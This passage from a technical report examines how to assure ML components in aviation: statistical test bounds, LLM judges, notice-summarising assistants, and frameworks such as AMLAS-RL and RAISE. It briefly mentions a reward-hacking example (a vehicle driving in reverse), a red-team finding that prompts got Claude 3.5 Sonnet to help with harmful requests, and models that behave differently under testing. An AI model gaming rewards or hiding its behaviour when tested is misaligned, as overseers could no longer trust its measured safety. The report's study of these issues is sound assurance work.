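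| Use | Possible harm | Independent check | Does the generator or labelling model need qualification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding training data | The detector learns an error | A person checks the labels; real photographs test the finished detector | Probably not |
| Labelling real data | A wrong label teaches the detector an error or hides a failure | A person checks every label in the final test | Not if the check is complete |
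| Searching for failures | The search misses a fault | Real flights confirm the failures it finds | Only if the team treats an empty search as evidence |
| Estimating a failure rate | The estimate is too low | Enough real tests to make the estimate unnecessary | Yes |

Checking every generated picture can be practical. At 30 seconds per picture, one person could check the corners in 40,000 pictures in about 333 hours, or 42 working days. This would verify the labels but not whether the pictures represent real conditions, so the team would still need a final test on real photographs.

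Qualifying a generator to estimate failure rates would be much harder. For a conventional tool, engineers specify the correct output and test whether the tool produces it. For the generator, they would have to specify that the detector fails as often on generated approaches as on real ones throughout the ODD. Testing that would require the real flights that the generator was meant to replace.

It may be more practical to qualify a program that checks the pictures. Tan points out that a deterministic checker can judge an output regardless of how it was produced, but only against a property that someone has written down. For the runway pictures, the checker could fit lines to the painted edges near each label and reject any picture in which a corner is more than half a pixel from its stated position. This is easier than finding the runway from scratch because the label already gives the approximate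 location. The checker would catch wrong geometry and mismatched labels, but it would miss reflections that are too faint unless someone could also specify how bright reflections on a wet runway should be.

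## How can free-form outputs be tested against a safety requirement?

The assistant that summarises notices to pilots must not omit or misstate a relevant runway closure in more than one briefing in 100,000. To test this, the team needs a definition of a correct summary that two graders would apply in the same way, and a way to grade a very large number of summaries.

### Turning "safe" into four checks

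| Requirement | How to check it | What the team has to settle first |
|---|---|---|
| No omitted closure | List the closures in the notices and look for each one in the summary | Does "airport closed" count as reporting that its runways are closed? |
| No invented restriction | List the restrictions in the summary and look for a notice that supports each one | Is it an invention to report a partial closure as a full one? |
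| Correct times | Compare each start and end time with the notice | Which time zone, and how much rounding? |
| Abstention when the source is unclear | Include unclear notices and see whether the assistant shows the original text instead of a summary | Who decides that a notice is unclear? |

The questions in the last column affect the failure count. *NOTAM-Evolve* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes an aviation notice (NOTAM) that closes Choiseul Bay airport to all operations but doesn't mention a runway. Typical systems report the closed airport and leave out the runway. A pilot who reads that summary won't land there, but a flight-planning program that searches for closed runways might miss the closure.

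The team also has to limit how often the assistant may abstain on clear notices. Otherwise, the assistant could meet the limits on omissions and inventions by always abstaining. An omitted closure can send a crew to a closed runway, while an invented one is more likely to cause an unnecessary diversion, so the safety assessment might allow a higher rate of inventions.

Grading text takes far more human time than grading runway corners. Once a person has labelled a runway photograph, a program can use that label to test every later network. A list of the closures in a briefing can also be reused, but a person still has to read each new summary to check whether it includes them. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the assistant meets the limit of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 correct summaries. At five minutes each, one person would need about 14 years to grade them, and would have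 to grade new summaries for the next version of the assistant.

A much smaller test is weak evidence, even if it finds no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) measures the strength of a clean result by how much more likely it is from an acceptable model than from one that fails twice as often. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely at a failure rate of 0.5% as at 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%. An assistant exactly at the limit would have a 90% chance of completing 10,000 briefings without a failure, compared with 82% for one that failed twice as often.

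### Many acceptable answers

Researchers who test language models on aviation notices mostly avoid scoring free text. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu and colleagues have models fill in fixed fields, such as the airport, the runway and the flights affected, and count an answer as correct only if the format and every field match exactly. Two flight dispatchers independently labelled 10,000 notices from 2024, with very high agreement, and a third resolved their disagreements.

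DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average score, 82.8% over four types of notice. A small model that the team had trained for the task scored highest on runway notices, at 83.6%, so it made at least one error in about one notice in six. Exact matching makes these scores reproducible, but it counts a wrong entry for the type of flight the same as a missed closure. Dangerous errors must therefore have occurred in fewer than one notice in six, but the scores don't show how many fewer.

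Free text can also go ungraded when it accompanies a structured answer. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on weather reports and transcripts of pilots' radio calls. Each model returns a label ("nominal" or "danger"), a confidence value and one sentence of advice that a system could display to pilots. Most set-ups reached an F1 score above 0.85, averaged over the two labels, on 94 synthetic scenarios. The score covers only the labels, so it doesn't show how often the advice was wrong.

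### Variation between runs

A language model normally chooses each next word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same briefing can produce a correct summary on one run and a wrong one on the next. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely word. *Knots* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a second study of notices by much the same team, tested a small model on notices about landing aids. The model's F1 score was about 95.9% at temperature 0 and fell steadily as the temperature rose to 1.

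Temperature 0 makes the assistant largely repeatable, but a repeatable assistant can misread the same notice every time. Suppose one assistant misreads the same one notice in 1,000 on every run and always reads the others correctly. A second assistant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading any given notice on each run. Both have the same failure rate. Running the same notices ten times would reveal nothing new about the first assistant, but each run would be a new test of the second. A majority vote over several runs would fix nearly all of the second assistant's errors and none of the first's.

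### Sensitivity to wording

The prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In *Knots*, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-Nano the same notices with three kinds of prompt. On notices about flight hazards, its F1 score was 55.0 with instructions alone, 73.3 when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 81.7 when it included five worked examples. Four other models given instructions alone scored between 63.5 and 66.2. On runway and taxiway notices, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1-Nano's score from 75.8 to 72.4. On notices about ground facilities, its scores with the three prompts were within a point of each other. A team can't assume that a prompt that works for one type of notice will work for another.

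The team can freeze its own prompt, but it can't control how authorities word the notices. Many of them don't follow the international format consistently, and terms vary by region. One way to test how the system handles this variation is to reword each test notice in several ways that keep its meaning. This quickly produces thousands of test cases, but they provide much less evidence than thousands of different notices would.

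### What 10,000 answers are worth

Suppose the team writes ten variants of each of 1,000 prompts and grades all 10,000 answers. How many independent tests these are worth depends on the within-prompt correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups:

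$$\rho = \frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts} + \text{variance within prompts}}$$

For the assistant that always misreads the same notices, ρ is 1. For the one that errs at random, it is 0. With *m* variants per prompt, the effective number of tests is the total number *n* divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, a formula from survey statistics. If ρ is 0.5,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{10{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.5} = \frac{10{,}000}{5.5} \approx 1{,}820$$

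If all 10,000 answers are correct, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 0.16%, while the naive calculation gives 0.03%. Writing more variants hardly helps, because at this correlation even an unlimited number of variants of 1,000 prompts would be equivalent to only 2,000 independent tests.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a similar loss. It collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones.

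A team can't measure ρ if every answer is correct, because there is no variance to divide up. A pilot test that finds a few failures doesn't solve the problem. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites simulations of medical trials in which pilot studies were usually too small to estimate the correlation well enough for planning. The safe choice is to assume a correlation of 1 and count prompts instead of answers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes this as the extreme case in which each group of related questions acts as a single observation. The 10,000 answers would then support a bound of only 0.3%.

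### Confident invention

An invented closure can read as fluently as a real one, so the crew can't recognize it by its style. In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) gave several models a simplified version of the farmer's river-crossing puzzle. Some produced elaborate wrong solutions that seemed to come from the familiar, harder version, though models that check their intermediate steps mostly avoided this. The assistant could make a similar mistake with a notice that resembles a routine closure but reopens the runway.

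Suppressing inventions can increase omissions. For *Knots*, an expert marked useful information outside the standard fields in 500 notices, and Liu and colleagues had a language model search for it in several roles. The first version found 96% of the expert's items, but 16% of what it reported was not on the expert's list. When the team added a stage in which the roles debated each item, that share fell to 8%, but the share of missed items rose from 4% to 7%. Some of the extra items were redundant rather than false, so the 16% and 8% figures aren't pure invention rates. The F1 score rose from 89 to 92, but this might not be an improvement for the pilots' assistant. Omissions are the more dangerous error there, so the two rates have to be reported separately.

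### Public questions and the Pre-Flight benchmark

*Pre-Flight* is a set of 300 multiple-choice questions, mostly about airport ground operations and aviation regulations. GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 44 models in the June 2026 table, at 82.7%. Brooker and Hughes compare this with an informal reference score of about 95%, from a few aviation professionals who answered some of the questions at a conference.

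The questions come from public manuals and regulations, so models may have learned the answers in training, just as a backbone may have seen test images. The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. Across 31 models, the average failure rate was about 23% on both ground operations and international rules, but 53% on US regulations. Brooker and Hughes suggest that much of the international material was in the training data. But US regulations are also freely available online, so this can't fully explain the gap. Wrong recorded answers account for part of it. On some questions, nearly all the models chose the same option, which differed from the recorded answer. Brooker and Hughes checked these questions against the regulations, corrected two answers and marked others for review.

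They are preparing a harder set of questions that they won't publish. The assistant's team has an easier remedy, which is to use new notices, since aviation authorities issue more than a million a year.

GPT-5.5's score of 82.7% can't be used to predict how often an assistant built on it would fail on briefings. The benchmark tests what a model remembers about aviation, using questions with four or five answers to choose from, while the assistant writes its own answers and has the relevant notices in its input. The questions also aren't a random sample of the briefings that crews receive, and a wrong answer about where to put safety cones is irrelevant to the risk of landing on a closed runway. The set is also too small, since even a perfect score on 300 questions would give an upper bound of only 1% on the error rate. Brooker and Hughes restrict the benchmark to operations that aren't safety-critical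 and warn against reading a high score as fitness for deployment. The benchmark is more useful for ruling out models, such as one that scored 25.3%, about what guessing would achieve.

### Inputs that no ODD can list

A few measurable conditions, such as distance and weather, are enough to define the runway detector's ODD, but nobody can list in advance everything that notices might mean. The 12,347 notices in *Knots* come from 1,484 airports and range from 3 to 1,541 words. Flight dispatchers chose the standard fields, but Liu and colleagues still found important information that fitted none of them, such as a mention of snow or a restriction on certain aircraft.

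The team can define an ODD by the form of the notices. The system might accept only notices that are in English, follow the standard format, have at most 300 words and cover approved subjects, and show all others to the crew in full. Software can check each condition. But a 40-word notice that meets them all can still combine two closures and an exception in a way that no test notice did.

The evidence therefore has to come mainly from random samples of real notices. These samples support a claim about notices like those issued during the test period. If a new kind of restriction appeared the following year, the test results would provide little evidence of how the assistant handles it.

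### Automated judges

Many teams use a second language model, called a judge, to grade the first one's output. A judge makes two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty summaries that it flags, and its specificity is the share of correct summaries that it passes. If the true failure rate is θ, the judge flags a proportion *p* of all summaries, which consists of true detections and false alarms:

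$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta)$$

Solving for θ gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language models. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of the summaries, the estimated failure rate is

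$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.03 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = \frac{0.01}{0.88} \approx 1.1\%$$

Among 10,000 summaries, about 114 are then faulty, and the judge flags 102 of them. It also flags 198 (2%) of the 9,886 correct ones. Two thirds of its flags are therefore false alarms, because correct summaries far outnumber faulty ones.

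The imbalance gets worse as failures become rarer. At the limit of one in 100,000, a million summaries would contain ten faulty ones. The judge would flag nine of them, along with about 20,000 correct ones.

The estimated failure rate is also very sensitive to the judge's specificity. If the specificity were 0.97 instead of 0.98, the same 3% of flags would give an estimate of zero. People have to measure the specificity by grading a sample of summaries, and typical samples are small. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers were similar. It correctly judged 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 0.968, and the study sets its corrected estimate to zero whenever the model judges less than 3.2% of pairs to be similar. With three false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about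 0.7% to 9%. People would have to grade about 780 million correct summaries to measure a specificity of 0.98 to within one in 100,000.

When failures are rare, it is therefore better for people to grade the assistant's output directly than to calibrate a judge. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a calibrated judge gives a more precise estimate than people grading the same number of answers. The judge in this example would meet that condition only if the failure rate were above about 2.9%. In their test on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of seven current judges met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

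A judge's error rates can also change with the model it grades. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0.88 in the example above. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same calibration for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The team would therefore have to recalibrate its judge for each new version of the assistant.

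Adding judges helps less when they make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven model families shared so many errors that they were worth about two independent judges. Repeated verdicts from one judge also share errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula for effective tests to these verdicts, separately for correct and incorrect answers. If the two groups were pooled, an accurate judge's consistently correct verdicts would look like repeated errors.

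A judge is more useful as a filter. If it flags 90% of dangerous summaries, the team can run it on 333,000 and have people read only the 6,700 or so that it flags. If none of those is faulty, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 100,000. False alarms add to the reading but don't bias the result. The bound depends on the 90% figure, which the team would probably have to measure by planting errors in correct summaries. Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones the assistant makes.

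### Fixed formats

Teams can avoid much of this difficulty by not letting the model write free text. In Nommon and Tecnalia's *GenAI models for ATM* (2026), a report on air traffic management, a small language model attaches any of 11 fixed labels to each notice, including "runway" and "closure". A program can grade these labels as easily as it grades runway corners. The model got all the labels right on 88% of 1,700 test notices, up from 78% before the team improved the training. At that rate, a briefing of 60 notices would contain about seven with a wrong label. The labels also don't show which runway has closed or when, so the crew would still have to read the notice.

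A more detailed format keeps that information. For each closure, the model could fill in a record with the runway, the times and the exact words that support it, and conventional software could write the summary from these records. Software can confirm that the quoted words occur in the notice and that the runway exists. It can often check the times too, because notices in the standard format give their start and end in fixed fields. These checks would catch many details that the model made up.

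Omissions are harder to stop, because a missing record contains nothing to check. But the standard format also includes a subject code, with a specific value for a closed runway, so software can raise an alarm when a notice has that code but no matching record. This check would miss a closure that an authority filed under another code. Any fixed format also discards information that its designers didn't anticipate, such as the snow in *Knots*.

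### Retrieval from approved sources

In retrieval, software looks up relevant facts in an approved database and adds them to the model's input. This can supply facts that a notice's writer assumes readers know, such as which runways belong to Choiseul Bay airport. It also shows a reviewer what information the model had.

In *NOTAM-Evolve*, retrieval raised accuracy modestly, from 69.0% to 72.1%. Having the model read five rewordings of each notice and take a majority vote raised accuracy to 74.0% without retrieval and 76.2% with it. Liu and colleagues gave every language model in their main comparison the same retrieved facts, and the best still averaged only 82.8%, so a model can misread information even when that information is correct.

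Retrieval can also cause omissions. If the software selects which notices the model sees and leaves out a closure notice, that closure can't appear in the summary. Each briefing has about 60 notices, so the team can avoid this by giving the model all of them and using retrieval only for facts about airports.

### Abstention

When the assistant abstains, it shows the crew the original notice, so a difficult notice adds reading time instead of causing an error. If it abstained on 5% of notices, a crew would have to read about three of the 60 in full, which seems acceptable.

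It is hard to know when the assistant should abstain. Brooker and Hughes cite evidence that models' stated confidence is often higher than their accuracy justifies, so the assistant's stated confidence is a poor guide. Disagreement between its answers to reworded notices may be a better one. The team could have the model read five versions of each notice and abstain unless all five answers agreed. If each reading were wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be wrong on only one notice in 100,000. But if the model misreads 1% of notices however they are worded, all five answers could agree and still be wrong on one notice in 100.

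Common test methods also discourage abstention. Exact matching and multiple-choice scoring both count it as an error, so a model that guesses scores at least as well as one that abstains. Four of the hardest *Pre-Flight* questions refer to a figure that the model doesn't receive, and Brooker and Hughes kept them to test whether the model can work out what the figure shows. The assistant should instead say that it lacks the figure.

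Testing whether the assistant abstains when it should requires notices that are unclear to experts as well as to the model. The labelling process in *NOTAM-Evolve* would produce some, because the two dispatchers occasionally disagreed. A third expert settled those cases to give each notice one right answer. The team could instead record the disagreements in the assistant's test set and require the assistant to abstain on those notices.

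## How have researchers extended the methods to other kinds of model?

Researchers have extended the assurance methods to models that learn by trial and error, to cars that follow a passenger's instructions, and to general-purpose models. An extension can produce new evidence about a model, such as a test result or a proof, or it can add a place in the safety case for such evidence. Most of the published extensions do the second. This helps reviewers see when evidence is missing, but it doesn't supply the evidence. For example, a template with a slot for the claim "the backbone's features are adequate for finding runways" doesn't show whether the claim is true.

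### AMLAS for models that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Nobody labels the right actions, so there is no labelled dataset for an assurance team to check. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS to this kind of learning as AMLAS-RL. They try it on a simulated delivery vehicle with two independently driven wheels. The vehicle must reach a goal in an area with eight unsafe zones and one obstacle, all randomly placed. Its 48 range sensors detect the goal, the zones and the obstacle, and it has enough energy for 250 time steps.

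The scoping stage is the same as in AMLAS and produces three requirements. The vehicle must reach the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

In the second stage, the runway team has to express an off-course hazard in terms of pixels. The vehicle's team can apply the system's requirements directly to the model, because the policy controls the whole vehicle. These requirements apply to whole missions, since the safety of a single action, such as turning left, depends on what follows. The team also tells the developers which requirements conflict with the task. Avoiding the zones and the obstacle can lengthen the route, so the reward has to balance avoidance against speed.

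AMLAS-RL changes the data management stage of AMLAS the most. Instead of three sets of data, the stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan that the developers don't see. The four properties that AMLAS requires of data apply to the simulator and the way training uses it. The simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy), supply sensor readings like those in service (relevance) and cover the operating environment (completeness). Training has to explore widely and return to important situations often enough (balance).

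During model learning, the developers record the reward function in the development log. The vehicle gains reward for getting closer to the goal and loses it for entering a zone or hitting the obstacle. A policy can collect a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the vehicle might learn to drive everywhere in reverse, which could damage its cargo. Imrie and colleagues therefore want verification to measure what the vehicle does, not how much reward it earns. During deployment, the error log has to cover the sequence of situations that led to each failure.

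The vehicle's results were as follows:

| | Required | Developers' test (1,000 missions) | Verification, random starts (500) | Verification, starts near the obstacle (250) | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

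For the model checking, the verification team reduced the vehicle to a model with a limited number of states, such as "in an unsafe zone with this much energy left". The team estimated the probabilities of moving between states from 5,000 further missions, and a program called PRISM then calculated the probability of each outcome.

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started close to the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues conclude that the team should go back to the data management stage and revise its plans. As intended, the hidden verification plan revealed a weakness before deployment that the developers' own test had missed.

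The passing results are weaker than they look. With 500 missions, a success rate of 60.8% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the results are averages. If the times followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 15.5 steps, more than a quarter of missions would exceed the limit. The printed formulas also contain errors. The reward subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would earn the vehicle 10 points, and the property meant to check that the vehicle reaches its goal uses the code for a collision. The low collision rates suggest that the experiment used the right formulas, but a verification team would have to confirm this.

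Training and verification also used the same simulator, Safety-Gymnasium. Imrie and colleagues consider it a perfect representation of the vehicle and its environment, which is fair because the vehicle exists only in simulation. Verifying a real vehicle this way would be circular, like training and testing a runway detector on pictures from one generator. The researchers plan to repeat the study with a physical robot.

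AMLAS-RL shows that a team without a labelled dataset can check the process that produced the model's experience, if it controls that process. The developers of the backbone detector don't control DINOv2's pretraining, and they can't write a training plan for a model that has already been trained. The hidden verification plan is easier to reuse. For the assistant that summarises notices, an independent team could write one that includes targeted briefings, such as notices that reopen a runway in wording normally used to close it.

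The original AMLAS can also improve a model of this kind. Habli and colleagues describe a reinforcement-learning system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can be dangerous. The first policy recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in 35% of 2,160 cases, while clinicians had made one in 3%. Following the model learning stage of AMLAS, the developers gave the model the change in dose as an input and added a penalty to its training loss:

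$$\lambda \,\max\big(|\Delta V| - 0.75,\; 0\big)$$

Here Δ*V* is the change in dose and λ sets the strength of the penalty. After retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of the same cases. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, but the hazard analysis led directly to a measurable change in the model.

### Safety cases for cars that follow instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes images and text and produces actions, such as a driving path. If a car with such a model accepts instructions from a passenger, it has hazards that an ordinary self-driving car doesn't. For example, a passenger might tell the car to reverse when a pedestrian is standing behind it. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) propose RAISE, a way to build safety cases for cars that use these models. Most of them work at York University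 in Canada, not the University of York, which developed AMLAS. They apply RAISE to SimLingo, a research system that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator.

RAISE keeps two established tools: hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which car engineers use to derive safety goals, and Goal Structuring Notation, which shows claims, context and evidence as linked boxes. Yu and colleagues list five functions of SimLingo, including reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as overtaking, making a U-turn and reversing. For each situation they consider what would happen if a function failed, and rate how severe, likely and controllable the result would be.

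They then add "safe events" to HARA, which normally covers only hazards. Safe events describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction. They are needed because a car that refused every instruction would never reach its destination.

The safety case uses two new argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts appropriate ones. Each pattern divides its claim by driving situation. Together they support the top claim that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but only under these conditions: SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor, its actions affect its later camera input, and the other road users behave randomly. The top claim therefore covers only simulated driving, where nobody can be hurt.

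The last step of RAISE is to search the system's existing documentation for suitable evidence for each of the lowest-level claims. Yu and colleagues describe no new tests of SimLingo, so the strength of the case depends on what SimLingo's developers happened to measure.

Testing the claims thoroughly would take a lot of work. Yu and colleagues point out that an instruction's safety depends on context, so each test has to combine an instruction with a traffic scene, and someone has to label each combination safe or dangerous. "Overtake now", for example, may be harmless on an empty road but fatal before a bend. Suppose the car may carry out at most one dangerous instruction in 1,000 in each of the nine situations. By the zero-failure formula, showing this would take about 3,000 independent tests per situation, or 27,000 in total, all without a failure. The claim about accepting appropriate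 instructions would need further tests.

Yu and colleagues leave several subjects to later work, including ambiguous or deliberately misleading instructions, inconsistencies between the model's different inputs, and how to handle uncertainty. Most of these hazards come from using a language model. The current patterns cover the part of the problem that a list of driving situations can describe. They add a useful place for evidence in the argument, but the evidence itself must come from other sources.

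### Connecting the model to the system and to ethics

The BIG Argument of Habli and colleagues (the letters stand for balanced, integrated and grounded) connects AMLAS to arguments about the whole system and about ethics. It has four parts, and three of them build on methods from the University of York:

| Part | Main claim | Source of the template | In the runway example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Benefits, remaining risks and limits on human autonomy are fairly distributed | PRAISE, a York method for ethics arguments | Passengers, crew and people living near the airport |
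| System | The system is safe throughout its life, both inside and outside its defined operating conditions | SACE, a York method for autonomous systems | The landing system, including the cross-check with satellite navigation |
| Purpose-specific model | The model meets the safety requirements allocated to it | AMLAS | The corner detector |
| General-purpose model | The model's capabilities don't cause unacceptable outcomes | An earlier proposal for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | The pretrained backbone |

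The system argument fills a gap in AMLAS, which assumes that the requirements it receives are correct. Habli and colleagues illustrate this with a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control this hazard, the alert system has to identify 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate them to within 200 metres, and report them within three hours of their start. A second hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system must not raise more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month. Developers can then apply AMLAS to the network's share of these requirements.

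The ethics argument covers questions that aviation safety cases usually leave out. Two of its claims are that no group bears a system's risks without getting any of its benefits, and that the system doesn't entrench existing inequalities. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into specific requirements.

Purpose-specific models often build on general-purpose ones, so the BIG Argument has an optional link between the two model arguments. This structure suits the backbone detector well, because the runway team could put its own training and test results in the purpose-specific argument and refer to a separate argument for the backbone. For the notices assistant, the case for retrieving facts from an approved database would also belong in the purpose-specific argument.

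But the general-purpose argument is about a different kind of risk. For each capability of the model, it includes a claim that either the capability can't cause an unacceptable outcome or some control reduces the risk. The evidence comes mainly from capability tests, independent audits and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Habli and colleagues' example is a joint British and American government evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found that specially written prompts could get the model to help with harmful requests. That result provides almost no information about how often a model leaves a closed runway out of a summary. For DINOv2, which only turns images into features, the top claim would probably be easy to support, but it wouldn't show whether those features locate runway corners.

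Habli and colleagues want developers to establish with high confidence that a model doesn't hide its behaviour during testing, whatever its eventual use. Such evidence would help assure the notices assistant, because its results on test briefings would not predict its performance in service if its model behaved differently when tested.

Habli and colleagues say that research on safety arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has not yet had independent scrutiny, and they call for case studies on real systems. The BIG Argument therefore offers a new place to put evidence about foundation models. It is a good place because a reviewer can see exactly which claims about the backbone are unsupported.

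### A catalogue of claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the parts from which a team could assemble a safety case, whereas AMLAS sets out the stages in which a team produces its evidence. Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at the Australian research agency CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies and classified the claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence falls into seven families, including tests, proofs, expert judgement, field data and analysis of a model's internal workings.

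They combine these parts into four patterns, one each for systems whose hazards emerge during testing, tasks that have no agreed right answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical thresholds.

The pattern for emerging hazards suits the notices assistant. The top claim would be that the assistant is safe for a particular task, in a stated context with stated controls. If testing showed that the assistant misread notices that reopen a runway, the team would explain the cause, add a safeguard and measure the remaining failure rate on fresh notices.

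The catalogue is more flexible than AMLAS, but it allows weaker arguments. In one sample argument, a new language model counts as safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. That would not be enough for the assistant, since nobody has shown that those models meet the limit of one faulty briefing in 100,000.

Lee and colleagues try the pattern for tasks without a right answer on a government system for evaluating tenders. Two people normally score each supplier's bid, and in the new process GPT-4o replaces one of them. No bid has a known correct score, so the claim is only that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency averaged 2.8% between a person and GPT-4o, compared with 3.0% between two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse and slightly better, and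 that the result is below their 5% acceptance limit.

The difference of 0.2 points is too small to support "slightly better", because its margin of error would be around 3 points if each tender counted as either consistent or inconsistent. The 5% limit would also have allowed two thirds more inconsistency than there was between two people. Agreement is weak evidence of quality, because a person and a model can share a misunderstanding.

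For the notices assistant, a similar claim would be that crews who read its summaries miss no more closures than crews who read the notices themselves. When failures are rare, showing this takes more testing than showing that the miss rate is below an absolute limit. Suppose crews miss a closure in one briefing in 100,000 when they read the notices and in two in 100,000 when they use the assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would need nearly two million briefings of each kind. The assistant also doesn't need this pattern, because there is a right answer to whether a notice closes the runway.

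Lee and colleagues state that they treat verification results as inputs and don't cover the processes that produce them, so their approach organises evidence that a team already has. Its one trial produced new measurements, but they came from an ordinary comparison of reviewers, which the team could have run without the catalogue.

### The French Confiance.ai programme

Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI in critical systems, put more effort into tools for producing evidence. It began in 2021, and its founding members included Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales. Its method covers everything from the first description of a function to its operation. *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods* (2024), from IRT SystemX, the research institute that led the programme, describes a catalogue in nine groups. Some groups cover steps in the engineering process, such as managing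 data, evaluating components and operating the finished system. Others deal with one property of a model, such as its robustness, explanations or uncertainty.

The Confiance.ai programme produced more than 130 guidelines and 50 tools, according to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025). The association, founded in September 2025, now maintains and publishes them under open-source licences. Industrial partners applied the methods to about a dozen problems, including automatic landing and object detection for self-driving cars. Renault used tools for robustness, explanations and monitoring to evaluate a system that inspects welds on vehicle frames. Such tools can measure something new about a model, so Confiance.ai meets the test better than the safety case patterns do for narrow components.

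The association also runs public competitions, including one on weld inspection in which more than 1,000 submissions raised a combined "trust score" from 30 to 85. A combined score has the same drawback as mean average precision in the stop-sign example. Picking the best of many entries also makes a clean record weaker evidence. If the organisers chose the winner from 1,000 entries on one set of test images, they would need more than three times as many images to support the same failure rate as they would if they had tested only one entry.

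Air Liquide, one of the partners, automatically counts gas bottles from camera images, but the counts were less accurate at night and in bad weather. In operation, it used generative AI to turn night images into day images, and its preprocessing also removed raindrops and snowflakes. The existing counting model then reached a precision above 98% without further training. This works for an inventory, where a wrong count costs money. For a runway detector, the same kind of preprocessing could misplace the runway's corners, as can happen in generated training pictures. IRT SystemX reports the improvement in counting but describes no method for showing that the altered images are accurate.

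Beyond this example, Confiance.ai and its successors have published little on assuring generative AI or foundation models, and no finished method. In 2024, the programme's partners listed generative AI among the subjects for future projects. In November 2025, the association wrote that new techniques such as generative AI bring new problems of trust that need more research.

Researchers have only just begun to extend the methods to other kinds of model. IRT SystemX's *IA industrielle et responsable* (2026) announces a project on generative and hybrid AI called CSIA, short for "trust in AI systems" in French. The project will use about ten industrial applications to develop methods and tools meant to complement the association's existing ones. It started in June 2026 and will last 48 months, so its full results may not appear until 2030.

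## Can the surrounding system compensate for weak evidence about the model?

The surrounding system can compensate for weak evidence about the model, provided that something simpler can detect the model's errors and the system then has a safe alternative. The runway detector meets both conditions for most large errors. The notices assistant meets them only if its designers restrict what it may write.

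### Why tests alone are not enough

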